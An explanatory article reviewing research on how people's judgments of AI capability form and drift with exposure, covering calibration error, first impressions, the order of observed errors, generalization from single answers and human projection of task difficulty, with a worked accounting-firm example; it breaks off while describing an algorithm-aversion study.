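# How First Impressions and Extended Use Shape Human Judgments of AI Capability

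## How time spent with a model can change a judgment of it

A capability judgment is a person's estimate of how well an AI model would do on a stated set of tasks. People often make these judgments about the language models behind chatbots and coding tools, mostly without writing them down. For example, a lawyer might decide that a model can summarise a contract unsupervised, or a teacher might decide that it can't mark an essay. These estimates can change as people use a model more, even when the model stays the same. Some of the changes are ordinary learning, and others make the estimates less accurate.

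How long someone has spent with a model matters most when other people act on that person's judgment of it. Such judgments come from evaluators, who assess what a model can do or how it behaves, including red-teamers, who try to bring out harmful abilities or failures. They also come from overseers, who review or can stop a model's actions while it is in use. One judgment may be based on an afternoon with the model and another on a year, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each.

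Suppose an accounting firm uses a model to read supplier invoices and enter the supplier, the amount and the tax code in its books. Dana has tried it for ten minutes on six invoices. It entered all six correctly, and she estimates that it would get nine in ten right. Marek has used it every working day for three months and estimates that it would get six in ten right.

Most people would side with Marek, who has seen several hundred more entries. That is reasonable, but he could be wrong. He may still be annoyed about the misread invoice that cost a client a late fee. His colleagues may pass him the difficult invoices. The developer may have replaced the model in the second month, so that half of what he remembers concerns a different system. Dana, however, may just have been lucky. The firm can settle part of the dispute by collecting 200 invoices whose correct entries it already knows, asking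 both accountants to estimate how many the model will get right, and then running it. The model might get 140 right, for example.

### Judgment, trust and reliance

Dana and Marek each gave a number for how often the model would succeed. Researchers who study people and machines have more often asked about trust, meaning a person's attitude towards relying on a system, and they usually measure it by questionnaire. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The review places trust in a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

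A capability judgment is one of the beliefs at the start of that chain. Trust is an attitude that rests partly on it. Reliance comes at the end and is an action, such as accepting, checking or ignoring the system's output. Many things can keep one link from leading to the next. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", and they mention operators who trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to engage it.

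Marek's three months with the model show how far trust and reliance can diverge. In his first week he scored it 3 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire and checked perhaps one entry in ten, because he gave it only small bills where a mistake did no harm. Now he scores it 5 out of 7 and checks every tax code, because he trusts it enough to give it the large invoices and has learned where its mistakes tend to be. Anyone who saw only the record of his checking would conclude that he had lost faith in it. The opposite can also happen. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't much trust.

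Raees and Papangelis also explain why a count of accepted answers is not very informative by itself. A user may accept an answer because she had already reached the same one, in which case the system changed nothing. The more important question is whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Beliefs are even harder to infer from behaviour. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), conversation logs show what users type next but reveal little of what they privately believe. Researchers usually have to ask people how capable they think a model is.

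Some philosophers doubt that "trust" is the right word for people's attitudes toward AI. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) describes their distinction between genuine trust, which implies that the trusted party has goodwill and moral obligations, and reliance, which is acting on the probability that a technology will work. A questionnaire score doesn't settle that argument, because it records an attitude that someone can hold without thinking that the software means well.

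### The error and how it drifts

The test on 200 invoices lets the firm put a number on each accountant's mistake. Let *t* stand for exposure, meaning how much a person has used or watched a given model. One can count it in answers, sessions, hours or months, and the choice matters: three months on the calendar may mean six hundred answers for one user and twenty for another. The error at exposure *t* is then

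e(t) = J(t) − C(t)

where J is the success rate the person expects and C is the success rate that testers measure on the same tasks. A positive error means that the person overrates the model, and a negative one that the person underrates it. With C at 140 out of 200, or 0.70, Dana's error is 0.90 − 0.70 = +0.20 and Marek's is 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10. Marek is closer, though he isn't right either. (C is itself an estimate. On 200 invoices its standard error is about three percentage points, too small to explain away either mistake.)

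Calibration is the match between a person's judgment of a model's capability (J) and the model's measured performance (C). Lee and See define it as the match between trust and capability. Their definition works well as an idea, but a trust score of 5 out of 7 can't be subtracted from a success rate of 0.70 because the two are in different units. J and C share a unit, so we can calculate the difference between them, provided that both refer to the same tasks.

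Calibration drift is a change in e(t) as exposure grows, towards accuracy or away from it. Comparing Dana with Marek cannot reveal drift, because it involves two people at one moment. To measure drift, the firm needs Marek's own estimate from his first day. Suppose he wrote down 0.80, when the model's success rate was already 0.70. Over three months of daily use, his error has gone from +0.10 to −0.10, so he now underestimates the model by as much as he first overestimated it. If he had written 0.95 on the first day, his error would have shrunk from +0.25 to −0.10, which is drift towards accuracy.

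A change in J alone doesn't show that a judgment has become less accurate. If Dana comes down from 0.90 to 0.70 over the summer while C stays at 0.70, she has learned what the model can do. Her judgment can also become inaccurate without changing. If the developer improves the model until it gets 85% of the invoices right, and Dana stays at 0.70, her error goes from zero to −0.15. Lee and See use the term "temporal specificity" for the ability of trust to follow such changes in capability from moment to moment.

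An overall error of zero can also hide errors on different kinds of input. Suppose half of the 200 invoices are printed and half handwritten, and the model gets 95 of the printed ones right but only 45 of the handwritten ones. Someone who expects an accuracy of 0.70 on both kinds has no error over the whole set, but her estimate is 25 points too low for print and 25 points too high for handwriting. It can't help her decide which entries to check. Lee and See call what she lacks functional specificity. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares people's confidence in a language model's individual answers with the model's accuracy, and separately scores how well that confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

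### Five reasons for a change

The simplest reason a judgment changes with exposure is that the person has more evidence. Dana had only six invoices. If the model succeeds on a random 70% of invoices, the probability that it gets six in a row right is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, so more than one newcomer in ten would see a flawless run and come away impressed. The standard error of a success rate calculated from *n* invoices is √(C(1 − C)/n), which is about 19 percentage points for six invoices and less than 3 for three hundred. More evidence should pull J towards C as long as the invoices a person sees resemble the ones in the test and the person keeps a fair tally, though few people keep one at all.

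A person may also come to read the same evidence differently. In his first week, Marek took the neat explanation under each entry as a sign that the entry was right. By the third month, he had noticed that wrong entries came with equally neat explanations. This change improved his judgment, but it could just as easily have got worse if one bad week had taught him to see a mistake in every unusual entry. The firm can detect such changes with an anchor item, a stored output of known quality that the same person judges again at intervals. If Marek gives a stored entry 8 out of 10 in March and 5 in June, the way he judges has changed, since the entry is the same.

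The tasks a person gives a model can also change. Seven in ten of the invoices that now reach Marek's desk are handwritten, because his colleagues have learned that he is good with them. The model's expected success rate on that mix is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.60. His estimate was exactly right for the work he sees but wrong for the firm's test set, and he had no way of knowing that the two differed. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, gives a real example of tasks varying with experience in its Economic Index report on learning curves. Requests about AI research and managing code came from users with the longest average time on the service, while requests for haikus and sports scores came from newer users. Rewording an instruction also changes the task. If a user learns to tell the model which tax rules apply and it then succeeds more often, a test that kept her old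 wording would miss the gain.

A group's average rating can change without anyone changing their mind, because some people leave the sample. Suppose ten accountants rate the model in April, five at 0.80 and five at 0.50, for an average of 0.65. By July, three of those who gave the lower rating have stopped using the model and skip the survey. The average among the other seven is 0.71. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, warn of this problem in online experiments at Microsoft, where the users with the most days of exposure are probably the most loyal. Anthropic acknowledges the same problem in its own data, which exclude anyone who signed up a year earlier and has since quit. Comparing newcomers with long-term users doesn't solve the problem, because people who sign up early may have been different to begin with.

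Finally, the model may have changed. The usage data in Anthropic's report come from one week in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was released, three months after Opus 4.5. Anyone who had used the service for six months had therefore formed part of their opinion on older models. Users can carry a complaint about one version over to the next without noticing, especially if the product keeps its name.

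Several of these reasons can operate at once, and some can cancel each other out. Marek may get harder invoices and a better model in the same month and report no change. Separating the reasons takes planned comparisons, such as regrading anchor items or rerunning old tasks on the current model.

### Novelty, familiarity and learned distrust

A novelty effect is a reaction to a system's newness that fades with use. The reaction can be favourable or unfavourable, though it is usually described as enthusiasm wearing off. Long, Gero and Chilton (2024), in *Not Just Novelty*, describe a desire to use new technology that starts high and diminishes as the technology comes to seem less magical. Smedegaard (2022), in *Novelty Knows No Boundaries*, starts from the broader experience of being unfamiliar with something, and surveys fields in which that experience leads to avoidance as well as exploration.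 Novelty can therefore raise or lower a person's judgment of a model's capability. One newcomer may be so impressed that software can read a crumpled receipt at all that she forgets to ask how often it reads one correctly, while another may mark the model down because the screen is confusing.

Novelty may have lowered participants' first judgments in a test of an augmented-reality headset for working alongside a robot. They thought the headset less dependable than the alternative, although they finished the task faster with it. *Design and Evaluation of an Augmented Reality Head-Mounted Display Interface* (2022) attributes this mismatch to novelty and expects it to fade. That remains a guess until someone observes the change over longer use, because a novelty effect and a lasting opinion look the same at first.

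Sadeghi and colleagues use "primacy" to mean engagement that grows as people adopt a new feature, the opposite of novelty. This can cause confusion because psychologists generally use "primacy effect" to mean the extra weight people give to whatever they encounter first.

People who use a system repeatedly learn how it behaves, and they may become more comfortable with it than their knowledge warrants. The knowledge raises or lowers their judgment of the system, depending on where that judgment started. The comfort is more likely to raise it, since a tool that no longer surprises anyone can feel like one that works. But familiarity with the task, rather than the machine, can have the opposite effect. Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Adopting AI* that familiarity "cut both ways" in American attitudes to autonomous technology, with people less supportive of automating things they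 were used to operating themselves. Their surveys asked about support for the technology, which isn't the same as an estimate of what it can do.

Learned distrust is the loss of confidence that comes from seeing a system fail. It may be justified, since a person who overestimated the system may have lowered their estimate to the correct level. Lee and See, by contrast, use "distrust" only for trust that falls short of what the machine can do. A related concept is algorithm aversion, the name Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave in *Algorithm Aversion* to forecasters' tendency to choose a human over a more accurate statistical method.

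Learned distrust directly lowers a person's judgment of a model, but it can indirectly raise that judgment by changing which tasks they give the model. After the model gets two handwritten invoices wrong, Dana might enter the handwritten ones herself and give it only printed ones. She would then see it succeed 95% of the time and, within a few weeks, overestimate how well it handles the firm's invoices as a whole. If she stopped using the model altogether, her estimate would stay where the two failures left it, even if the model improved.

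## Experiments on errors seen early or late

Suppose the accounting firm takes ten of the model's stored entries, seven right and three wrong, and shows them to two new employees. One sees the three wrong entries first and the other sees them last. Both see the same work overall, so anyone keeping a tally would estimate 0.70 in either case. If the firm repeats this with many people and those who saw the errors first give lower estimates on average, the order must be the cause.

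Most experiments on first impressions of AI use some version of this design. Researchers fix the system's overall accuracy, randomly assign people to one order or another, and compare the groups. Both groups have the same C and the same exposure, so any difference in their errors comes from J.

Psychologists call it a primacy effect when the earliest information weighs most, and a recency effect when later information does. A recency effect can arise without any prejudice. Suppose an employee moves her estimate a fifth of the way towards each new entry, counting a right entry as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If she starts at 0.70, she ends at 0.87 when the errors come first and at 0.48 when they come last, because older entries count for less. A primacy effect requires something more, such as losing interest after the first few entries or explaining away later successes as luck.

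The results also depend on when the researchers ask. After three entries, the correct tally is 0 for one employee and 1 for the other. Ratings averaged over a whole session will therefore differ between the two orders even if nobody is biased. The clearest evidence is an estimate that people give after they have seen every entry.

### Insects and cooking videos

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed 111 people 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals. An entomologist on the team wrote a name for each photograph, and the names were presented as an image classifier's output. Nineteen were right and 21 wrong, an accuracy of 47.5%. Half the participants saw all the right names first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. About half of each group had at least a year of university coursework in entomology, while the rest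 knew little or nothing about the subject.

At the end, everyone estimated the classifier's accuracy. The novices overestimated it regardless of the order they had seen. Among the people who knew insects, those who had seen the right names first gave significantly higher estimates than those who had seen the wrong names first. This is a fairly convincing primacy effect, because both groups had seen all 40 photographs by then.

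Participants also rated their trust after every five photographs. The experienced people who saw the right names first gave higher ratings on average, but this is weaker evidence, because even a perfect tally checked at the same eight moments would average about 0.80 in that order and 0.17 in the other. What people wrote afterwards is stronger evidence. Of the 28 experienced participants who saw the right names first, 21 said their trust had started high and then fallen, as it should have. Of the 27 who saw the wrong names first, only 8 said their trust had risen, and 11 said they had never trusted the system. One of those 11 wrote, "I only became surer that my distrust was the appropriate response."

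The novices probably showed no order effect because they couldn't tell which names were wrong, and nobody told them. Nourani and colleagues suggest this explanation, and add that novices might behave like the experts if they could recognise the errors.

The arrangement was also extreme. If someone shuffled the 40 photographs, the chance of all 21 errors coming first would be about one in 131 billion. Real users meet clusters of errors, for example when they start with their hardest problem, but they rarely see 21 failures followed by 19 successes.

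A second experiment used a real model and gave people more freedom. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems*, built a tool that searched cooking videos for actions and objects. Students used it to check whether kitchen staff in 30 videos had followed a list of rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules concerned things the model recognised reliably, like carrots, four concerned things it often got wrong, like pineapples, and a ninth checked whether participants were paying attention. Of the 110 students in the analysis, 57 saw the model's strengths first and 53 saw its weaknesses first. About half of each group also saw explanations, including the video segments behind each answer and the model's confidence in what it had detected.

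The students then estimated how accurately the model detected particular items. The researchers measured calibration directly by comparing these estimates with the share of the model's reported matches that were correct in the same videos. Students who had seen the model's weaknesses first gave lower estimates for the items it detected well, and underestimated its accuracy on them. They were also less sure of their estimates. For the items it detected poorly, the researchers found no difference between the orders, possibly because many of the errors were missed matches, which are harder to spot than false ones.

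Yet the students with the lower opinion of the model got significantly fewer of the rules wrong. So people who saw the model do well at first judged its strengths more accurately, but scored worse on the task, than people who saw it do badly at first. Both effects were modest, with order accounting in each case for about 6% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained.

Nourani and colleagues attribute the trade-off to over-reliance. They argue that students who saw the model succeed early kept accepting its answers when it was wrong, while the others learned to check for themselves. This is plausible, but the evidence that order changed how much students relied on the model or checked its answers is thin. The students who saw strengths first did report using the explanations more, but the number of searches per rule didn't depend on order. They also didn't reach the rules that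 the model handled badly until the end of the task, when they may have been tired.

If the explanation is right, whether it is better to see errors early or late depends on the task. Someone who has to catch a model's mistakes may benefit from seeing a few at the start, even if they then underestimate the model. An evaluator who has to report what the model can do would write a less accurate report after seeing the same early mistakes.

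Explanations didn't remove the order effects. They made students more confident in predicting how the model would classify new images, but no more accurate. Students got about 60% right with or without explanations, where guessing would get 50%. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested a debugging exercise meant to teach people when to rely on an AI system, but it also didn't work as intended. In their study of 234 people, the exercise lowered reliance, and they suspect this was because it exposed the system's weaknesses too early.

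### One error in fourteen

The insect classifier was wrong more often than not, which may have made its errors unusually hard to forget. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) studied a much more accurate system. Its 364 participants each judged 14 images that an AI had supposedly classified, and learned the correct answer after each one. Some saw no errors, while the others saw exactly one, either on the first image, on the last, or at a random position.

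The error was always a false alarm, in which the AI flagged something harmless. It could be severe or minor, according to ratings that the researchers had collected from another 117 people. Half the participants played a military operator looking for security risks, and half played a social media moderator protecting teenagers. At the end they answered a trust questionnaire, with these average scores out of 5:

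| Severity | Error first | Error at random | Error last | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

A minor error made almost no difference, regardless of when it came. A severe error did the most damage at the end, which looks like a recency effect, the opposite of what happened in the insect experiment. One participant who saw an early error described the AI as going "from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

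The evidence for recency is weaker than it looks in the table. The two groups that saw no error differ by 0.14 points for no obvious reason, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The gap between a severe error at the start and one at the end is 0.26. When Freel and colleagues compared pairs of conditions, they found significant differences only in the military setting, between a severe late error and either a minor error or none. They list no significant difference between a severe error at the start and one at the end. When they left out the people who had seen no errors, the interaction between timing and severity was no longer significant (p = 0.08).

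Other studies of timing have had mixed results. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) asked 208 people to evaluate 14 legal cases with algorithmic advice, and found that trust fell after both early and late errors. In *When Algorithms Err*, Kim, Yang and Zhang found that the effect of a large error on reliance depended on whether it came early or late. According to Nourani and colleagues' summary of that work, early errors reduced people's reliance on the algorithm, while late ones reduced it only temporarily.

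These results may be more compatible than they look. Freel's participants answered the questionnaire straight after the last image, so those who saw a late error had no chance to regain trust. If a late error causes a sharp but temporary drop in trust, another ten correctly classified images might have changed the ranking. The study also measured trust, so it can't show whether people expected the classifier to be wrong more often or simply felt more wary of it.

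### When people correct the model

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) was the largest of these studies and found the smallest effects. It tested whether order would worsen the feedback that people give when they correct a model. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box marking where a fictitious model had supposedly found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place.

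In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 photographs, and the model placed 60% of its boxes correctly. Its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed level for a third. At the end, the groups' average ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness were 3.06, 3.13 and 3.11 on a seven-point scale. The boxes that participants placed themselves were equally accurate across the groups.

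The researchers did find one small primacy effect. When the model had misplaced a box on a difficult photograph, people who had seen most of its errors early agreed with it slightly less. Their boxes overlapped the model's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other two groups. The participants seem to have been unaware of this, since their ratings didn't differ between the groups.

In the second experiment, 354 people judged two sets of 40 photographs. The model got 40%, 60% or 80% of the first set right, depending on the group. The researchers then said that they were updating the model, and every group saw the same second set, with 60% right. Because the groups had seen different numbers of errors, the experiment tested whether a first session affects the next one, rather than order alone. The first session showed no effect on participants' agreement with the model or their ratings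 of it in the second. The announced update may explain this, because people who believe that a model has changed have good reason to judge it afresh. Pesenti and colleagues note that an earlier study by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan also found no order effect on trust across several sessions.

Part of the contrast with the insect experiment must come from how strongly the researchers varied the order. A random shuffle of Pesenti's 40 photographs would put as few as 8 of the 24 correct boxes in the first half about once in ninety tries, which is unusual, but an ordinary user could run into it. Pesenti's groups also had about 120 people each, compared with 28 in the insect experiment, where only a large difference could have reached significance. The researchers combined ratings of perceived accuracy and trust into one score, which could have hidden an effect on people's estimates of particular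 abilities, like the one in the cooking study.

### Whether a first impression lasts for days

The order effects described so far all appeared within a single sitting. In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) followed 201 people through three sessions held two days apart. In each session, participants searched twice for the one house out of twelve that met a list of requirements. They could ask an assistant for a suggestion and check it against the list before submitting it. Within a session, the assistant's suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. The researchers tested all eight possible sequences of correct and wrong sessions, with about 25 people in each.

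Trust could recover from a bad start. People who had a bad session followed by two good ones trusted the assistant more after each good session. Their average trust across the three sessions didn't differ significantly from that of people who had one bad and two good sessions in a different order. Order seemed to matter when people had only one good session. Their average trust was higher when that session came first than when it came last. Tolmeijer and colleagues concluded that making a good first impression is more valuable than repairing trust later.

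That conclusion relies on averages taken across the sessions, which are misleading here for the same reason as in the insect study. Someone who simply tracked the share of sessions that had been good so far would average 0.61 with the one good session first and 0.11 with it last. An unbiased person would therefore show the difference that the researchers attribute to first impressions. The same method would also predict a large gap between the groups with two good sessions, but the researchers found none, so their participants weren't simply tracking the assistant's record either.

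The results are also noisy because each group had only 25 people. In the first search, before anyone had seen a suggestion, the share of people who opened the assistant ranged from 54% to 85% across the eight groups. At the start of the third session, 33% of one group opened the assistant, compared with 63% of another group with the same history of two bad sessions. The study gives good evidence that trust can recover within a week, but much weaker evidence that a first impression lasts that long.

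### From simulated classifiers to language models

The insect classifier, the face detector and the housing assistant all gave answers that the researchers had fixed in advance, and Freel's classifier was at least partly simulated. This gives tight control over what people see, but it restricts each system to one narrow task and to answers, such as a name or a box, that are plainly right or wrong. A language model, by contrast, can do thousands of tasks and can produce a long argument for a wrong answer.

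*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing first impressions of such a model. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much that record affected people's willingness to follow the model.

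A model's record affected its persuasiveness only if people learned the correct answer after each conversation. With that feedback, a model that had been right persuaded people 67% of the time, and one that had been wrong 21% of the time. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues regard the two models as equally persuasive. Much like the novices looking at insects, the people without feedback had seen a run of errors without recognising them, so the errors did not make the model less persuasive.

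Reliance on the language model also started high. A good record didn't raise it much, and it fell only when people saw evidence of errors. If this is typical, early successes with a chatbot will have little effect on a newcomer's opinion, because the newcomer already expects them, while early failures will have more. What people have heard about a model can also shape their opinion of it. Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, found that people agreed more with an interview-training system when its introduction described the model as more advanced.

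Jones's groups saw different numbers of errors, so the experiment can't separate the effect of order from the effect of accuracy. Two other recent studies with generative models also don't compare the same errors in two orders, although this would be easy to do with a language model's stored answers. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied how often a diagram-drawing tool failed and whether it failed on easy or hard tasks. *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations* describes an experiment in which 68 people read a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, but everyone saw the error on the third question.

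The older experiments suggest that order effects should be strongest among people who can recognise a mistake, such as a programmer who runs code the model wrote, and weakest where nobody finds out whether the answer was right.

Laboratory experiments probably understate the harm of a bad start in one respect. Participants who had seen 21 wrong insect names still had to look at the 19 right ones, whereas people using a real product can give up on it, as Dana might, and miss its later successes. The housing study allowed this to some extent, because participants didn't have to open the assistant. Among those who received three sessions of bad advice, the share who opened it fell from 54% in the first search to 29% in the last.

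## What people infer from one success or one failure

What people infer from an error depends on which question the model got wrong, but experiments on the order of errors treat one error much like another. If the accounting firm's model adds up an invoice incorrectly, Dana may decide that it can't prepare a tax return either, but still let it write a polite reminder to a customer. She has only seen it add up an invoice, so she has to guess how it would do on the other two tasks.

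*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the rule behind such guesses the human generalization function and writes it as b(x | x′, f). Here f is the model, x′ is a question the person has seen it answer, and x is a question they haven't. The value of b is the probability the person assigns to the model answering x correctly. Subtracting b(x | f), their belief before seeing the answer to x′, shows how much that answer changed their mind.

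The researchers measured these changes in an online survey. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then gave a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections of language model tests, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. The survey produced 18,972 examples.

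In a pilot that paired questions at random, seeing the answer to one question usually didn't change people's beliefs about the other. To find more pairs that did change beliefs, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which ones would, and favoured those in later rounds. BERT predicted that a wrong answer would change a belief about another question 46% of the time, and a right answer 32% of the time. Both figures are probably too high for random pairs, because BERT learned mostly from pairs that the researchers had picked to produce changes. But in the survey data too, people changed their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

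The predicted changes in people's expectations mostly make sense. A wrong answer about chemistry affects what people expect on a question about metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom doesn't affect what they expect in arithmetic. A right answer to a simple question about colours has little effect on what they expect in chemistry, but a wrong answer is more likely to change it.

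People judge colleagues in much the same way, and it usually works because a person who is good at one task tends to be good at related ones. This may not be true of a model. Llama-2 70B, for example, correctly tracked which positions three football players held after a series of swaps, then failed a puzzle with almost the same wording. People who saw the first answer had thought the model more likely to solve the second puzzle as a result.

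Even for humans, one success can be weak evidence about a very similar question. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes everyday problems in which changing one word made both people and language models fail. Both could tell when a bowl of soup would get warmer, but did badly when the soup was on the table and the answer was "colder". Researchers, like other users, can infer too much from one success. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a language model answers like a human on one task, researchers may expect its performance to carry over to related tasks as a human's would.

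### How a more capable model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two imaginary models. Model A answers every arithmetic question correctly and no others. Model B answers every arithmetic and multivariable calculus question correctly but fails every single-variable calculus question, though students normally learn single-variable calculus before multivariable. On a test with 100 questions of each kind, A would get 100 right and B would get 200.

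Suppose someone tests each model before using it. They see A fail at calculus and use it only for arithmetic, so every answer they get is right. They see B solve a hard calculus problem, assume it can solve easier ones, and give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question. A third of B's answers are wrong, even though B can do everything A can and more.

Whether this user would have been better off with A depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A produces 100 right answers and no wrong ones, while B produces 200 right and 100 wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, both models are worth 100. If it does nine times as much harm, A is still worth 100, but B is worth 200 − 900 = −700.

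To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues compared eight of them with the expectations that BERT predicted people would have. They scored each expectation as

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the cost of a wrong answer relative to the gain from a right one. They then rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. A high score means that people expect success where the model succeeds and failure where it fails. Someone facing a cost of α should use the model only if they think it has at least an α/(1 + α) chance of being right, which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

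At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569, and the small model Alpaca had the lowest, 0.466. At the 99% threshold they switched places, with GPT-4 lowest at 0.379 and Alpaca highest at 0.392. Right answers hardly count at that threshold, so the score depends almost entirely on what people expect on the questions the model gets wrong. People see more right answers from a more capable model, so they expect more of it on other questions, including ones it will get wrong, while a weak model's frequent failures keep them cautious.

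The reversal is tiny, however. People's expectations on the questions each model got wrong were only one or two percentage points higher for GPT-4 than for Alpaca, and above 60% for both. Each score came from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and GPT-4 gets most such questions right, so its score at the 99% threshold depends on relatively few failures. The scores also used BERT's predictions instead of people's actual beliefs about these models, and those predictions covered only what people infer from one answer. The calculus example proves that a better model can produce worse results in use, but the measurements are weak evidence that this happens with real models. All eight models are also now several generations old.

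### Easy mistakes and hard successes

The user of model B assumed that anything able to solve a hard problem could also solve an easier one. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, explain why this is a sensible way to judge people. Suppose an employer thinks that a new accountant is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong accountants get 95% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones right, while weak accountants get 60% and 10%. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities that the newcomer is strong:

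| What the employer sees | Probability that the accountant is strong |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Failure on an easy task | 11% |
| Failure on a hard task | 31% |
| Success on an easy task | 61% |
| Success on a hard task | 86% |

Failing an easy task is stronger evidence about a person's ability than failing a hard one, and succeeding at a hard task is stronger evidence than succeeding at an easy one. Dreyfuss and Raux hypothesize that people reason about AI in the same way, using their own sense of what is hard, and call this human projection. In their model, a person assigns a task the difficulty λδ<sub>H</sub> + (1 − λ)δ<sub>A</sub>, where δ<sub>H</sub> is its difficulty for humans, δ<sub>A</sub> is its difficulty for the AI, and λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1.

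The researchers tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed about as often on problems people found easy as on those they found hard.

The researchers then asked 911 people how likely ChatGPT was to solve particular problems. The average estimate was 80%, almost exactly its actual success rate. But participants gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, although its actual success rate was roughly the same for both. The overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out in the average.

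Next, participants saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on another problem and revised an earlier estimate of its chances on a hard problem. A success on a problem that humans find hard raised their estimates by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, going by the slope that Dreyfuss and Raux report. A failure on an easy problem lowered estimates by only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. In this test, the problem's difficulty mattered more when ChatGPT succeeded than when it failed. That may be partly because the estimates were always about a hard problem, which was more like the hard problems ChatGPT solved than the easy ones.

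More experience doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. In another experiment, 117 people made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI got 66% right on both easy and hard problems, while the humans got 78% right on easy problems and 23% on hard ones. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI.

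When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants ended up with the best policy, and 34% used the AI for everything. When the researchers described it as a "black box" and removed the humanlike features, the figures were 73% and 15%. This fits human projection, because someone who sees the AI succeed on hard problems will assume it will also succeed on easy ones.

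Some participants may have been unlucky, though. Someone who split the 30 easy problems evenly would have seen 15 results from each side, and the standard error of the difference would have been about 16 points, larger than the true gap of 12. Bad luck can't easily explain the difference between the two presentations, but with fewer than 60 people in each group, the size of that difference is uncertain. The mistake would also have lowered scores only slightly. On the final 20 problems, the best policy would average 14.4 correct answers, and using the AI for every problem would average 13.2.

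Dreyfuss and Raux also tested projection with a real product, a parenting chatbot called Dewey. They showed 905 current or expectant parents conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. Some mistakes were ones a person might make, like answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. Others were stranger, like recommending baby food. Parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally useless.

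People who saw the stranger mistakes lowered their estimates of Dewey's performance by 80% more than people who saw the more human ones. Afterwards, 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so the difference came from which of its mistakes they saw. Parents rated a large majority of its answers as highly useful.

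There is fairly good evidence that people project human difficulty onto AI, but how far this misleads them depends on the model. Projection can cause errors when AI and humans struggle with different things, as was the case for a 2023 model on school mathematics. If another model failed mostly on problems that people also find hard, projection would make their estimates more accurate. Dreyfuss and Raux open their paper with the popular saying that hard problems are easy for AI and easy ones hard. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested this saying and that it can't predict which tasks will be difficult for AI, but projection can cause errors even if the saying is false.

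### Betting against the better forecaster

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people can lose confidence in a machine even when its mistakes are ordinary. In the first of their five studies, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done, as a percentile of their class. Some made 15 practice predictions and then saw the true results. Others watched a statistical model make the predictions, made their own alongside the model, or skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions for ten new students or on the model's. The bonus was a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

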